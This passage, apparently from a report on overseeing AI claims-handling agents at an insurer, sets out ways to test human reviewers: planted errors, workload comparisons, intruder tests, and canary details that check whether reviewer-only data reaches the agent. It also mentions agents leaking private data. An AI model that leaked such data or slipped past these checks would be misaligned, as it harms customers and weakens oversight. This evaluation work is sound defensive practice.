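No published experiment appears to have compared how well people review an AI agent's work under different levels of masking. The record-matching studies varied the masking but didn't involve an agent, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people reviewing agents but didn't mask personal data.

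*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how freely an agent could act and measured whether people noticed privacy leaks. Among 390 participants unaffected by errors in the leak detector, people correctly perceived leakage 69.0% of the time when the agent's autonomy depended on the risk, compared with 62.9% when it had no autonomy and 60.7% when it had full autonomy. Selective interruptions may therefore help people notice leaks, but the experiment doesn't show which data a reviewer needs.

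An insurer will have to run its own comparison. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing different interfaces as one way to evaluate oversight. The insurer could randomly assign claims to two displays, plant errors in some of the claims, and measure hits, false alarms and review time. It would need about 250 planted errors per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 85% and 75%. If ten reviewers together handle 600 claims a day and one claim in 100 contains a planted error, the test would take about 83 working days, or longer if reviewers differ greatly in skill.

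People who didn't design the display should choose some of the errors, or the test will cover only those the designers expected. The payment system must block every planted claim, even if a reviewer approves it. Frequent planted errors may make reviewers more alert than usual, so the measured hit rate could be too high.

This alertness can be useful if the insurer keeps planting errors indefinitely. The EDPS describes airport scanners that insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately show staff whether they caught them. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which a company gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their judgement makes a difference.

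Reid and colleagues recommend comparing reviewers' results under a normal workload with their results when they have enough time. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors with enough time but 60% under a normal workload, showing more data probably won't solve the problem. If they catch 60% in both conditions, the display may be missing evidence, or the evidence may be too hard to notice.

Intruder tests like the one mentioned earlier measure how much the display exposes. The testers should play different readers, such as a neighbour, a clinic's bookkeeper or someone with a stolen account, and some should use a chatbot with web search. The insurer should record both correct and wrong matches. It can limit exposure from the test by using volunteers' records or realistic synthetic ones.

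The testers should also check whether data in fields that only the reviewer can see reach the agent. They can put an invented detail, such as a distinctive birth date, in one of those fields, then search the agent's later messages and memory for it. Because agents often paraphrase, a person has to read some of the messages too.

Reconstruction exercises test whether reviewers understand what the agents did. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers completed cases and asking them to explain what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The insurer measures accuracy, time and confidence, and counts the exchanges between agents that reviewers missed. A claims reviewer may do badly at this and still be good at stopping wrong payments. If the engineers who have to fix the agents do badly, that is a reason to add trace steps to the engineers' display, not to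 show claims reviewers more customer data.
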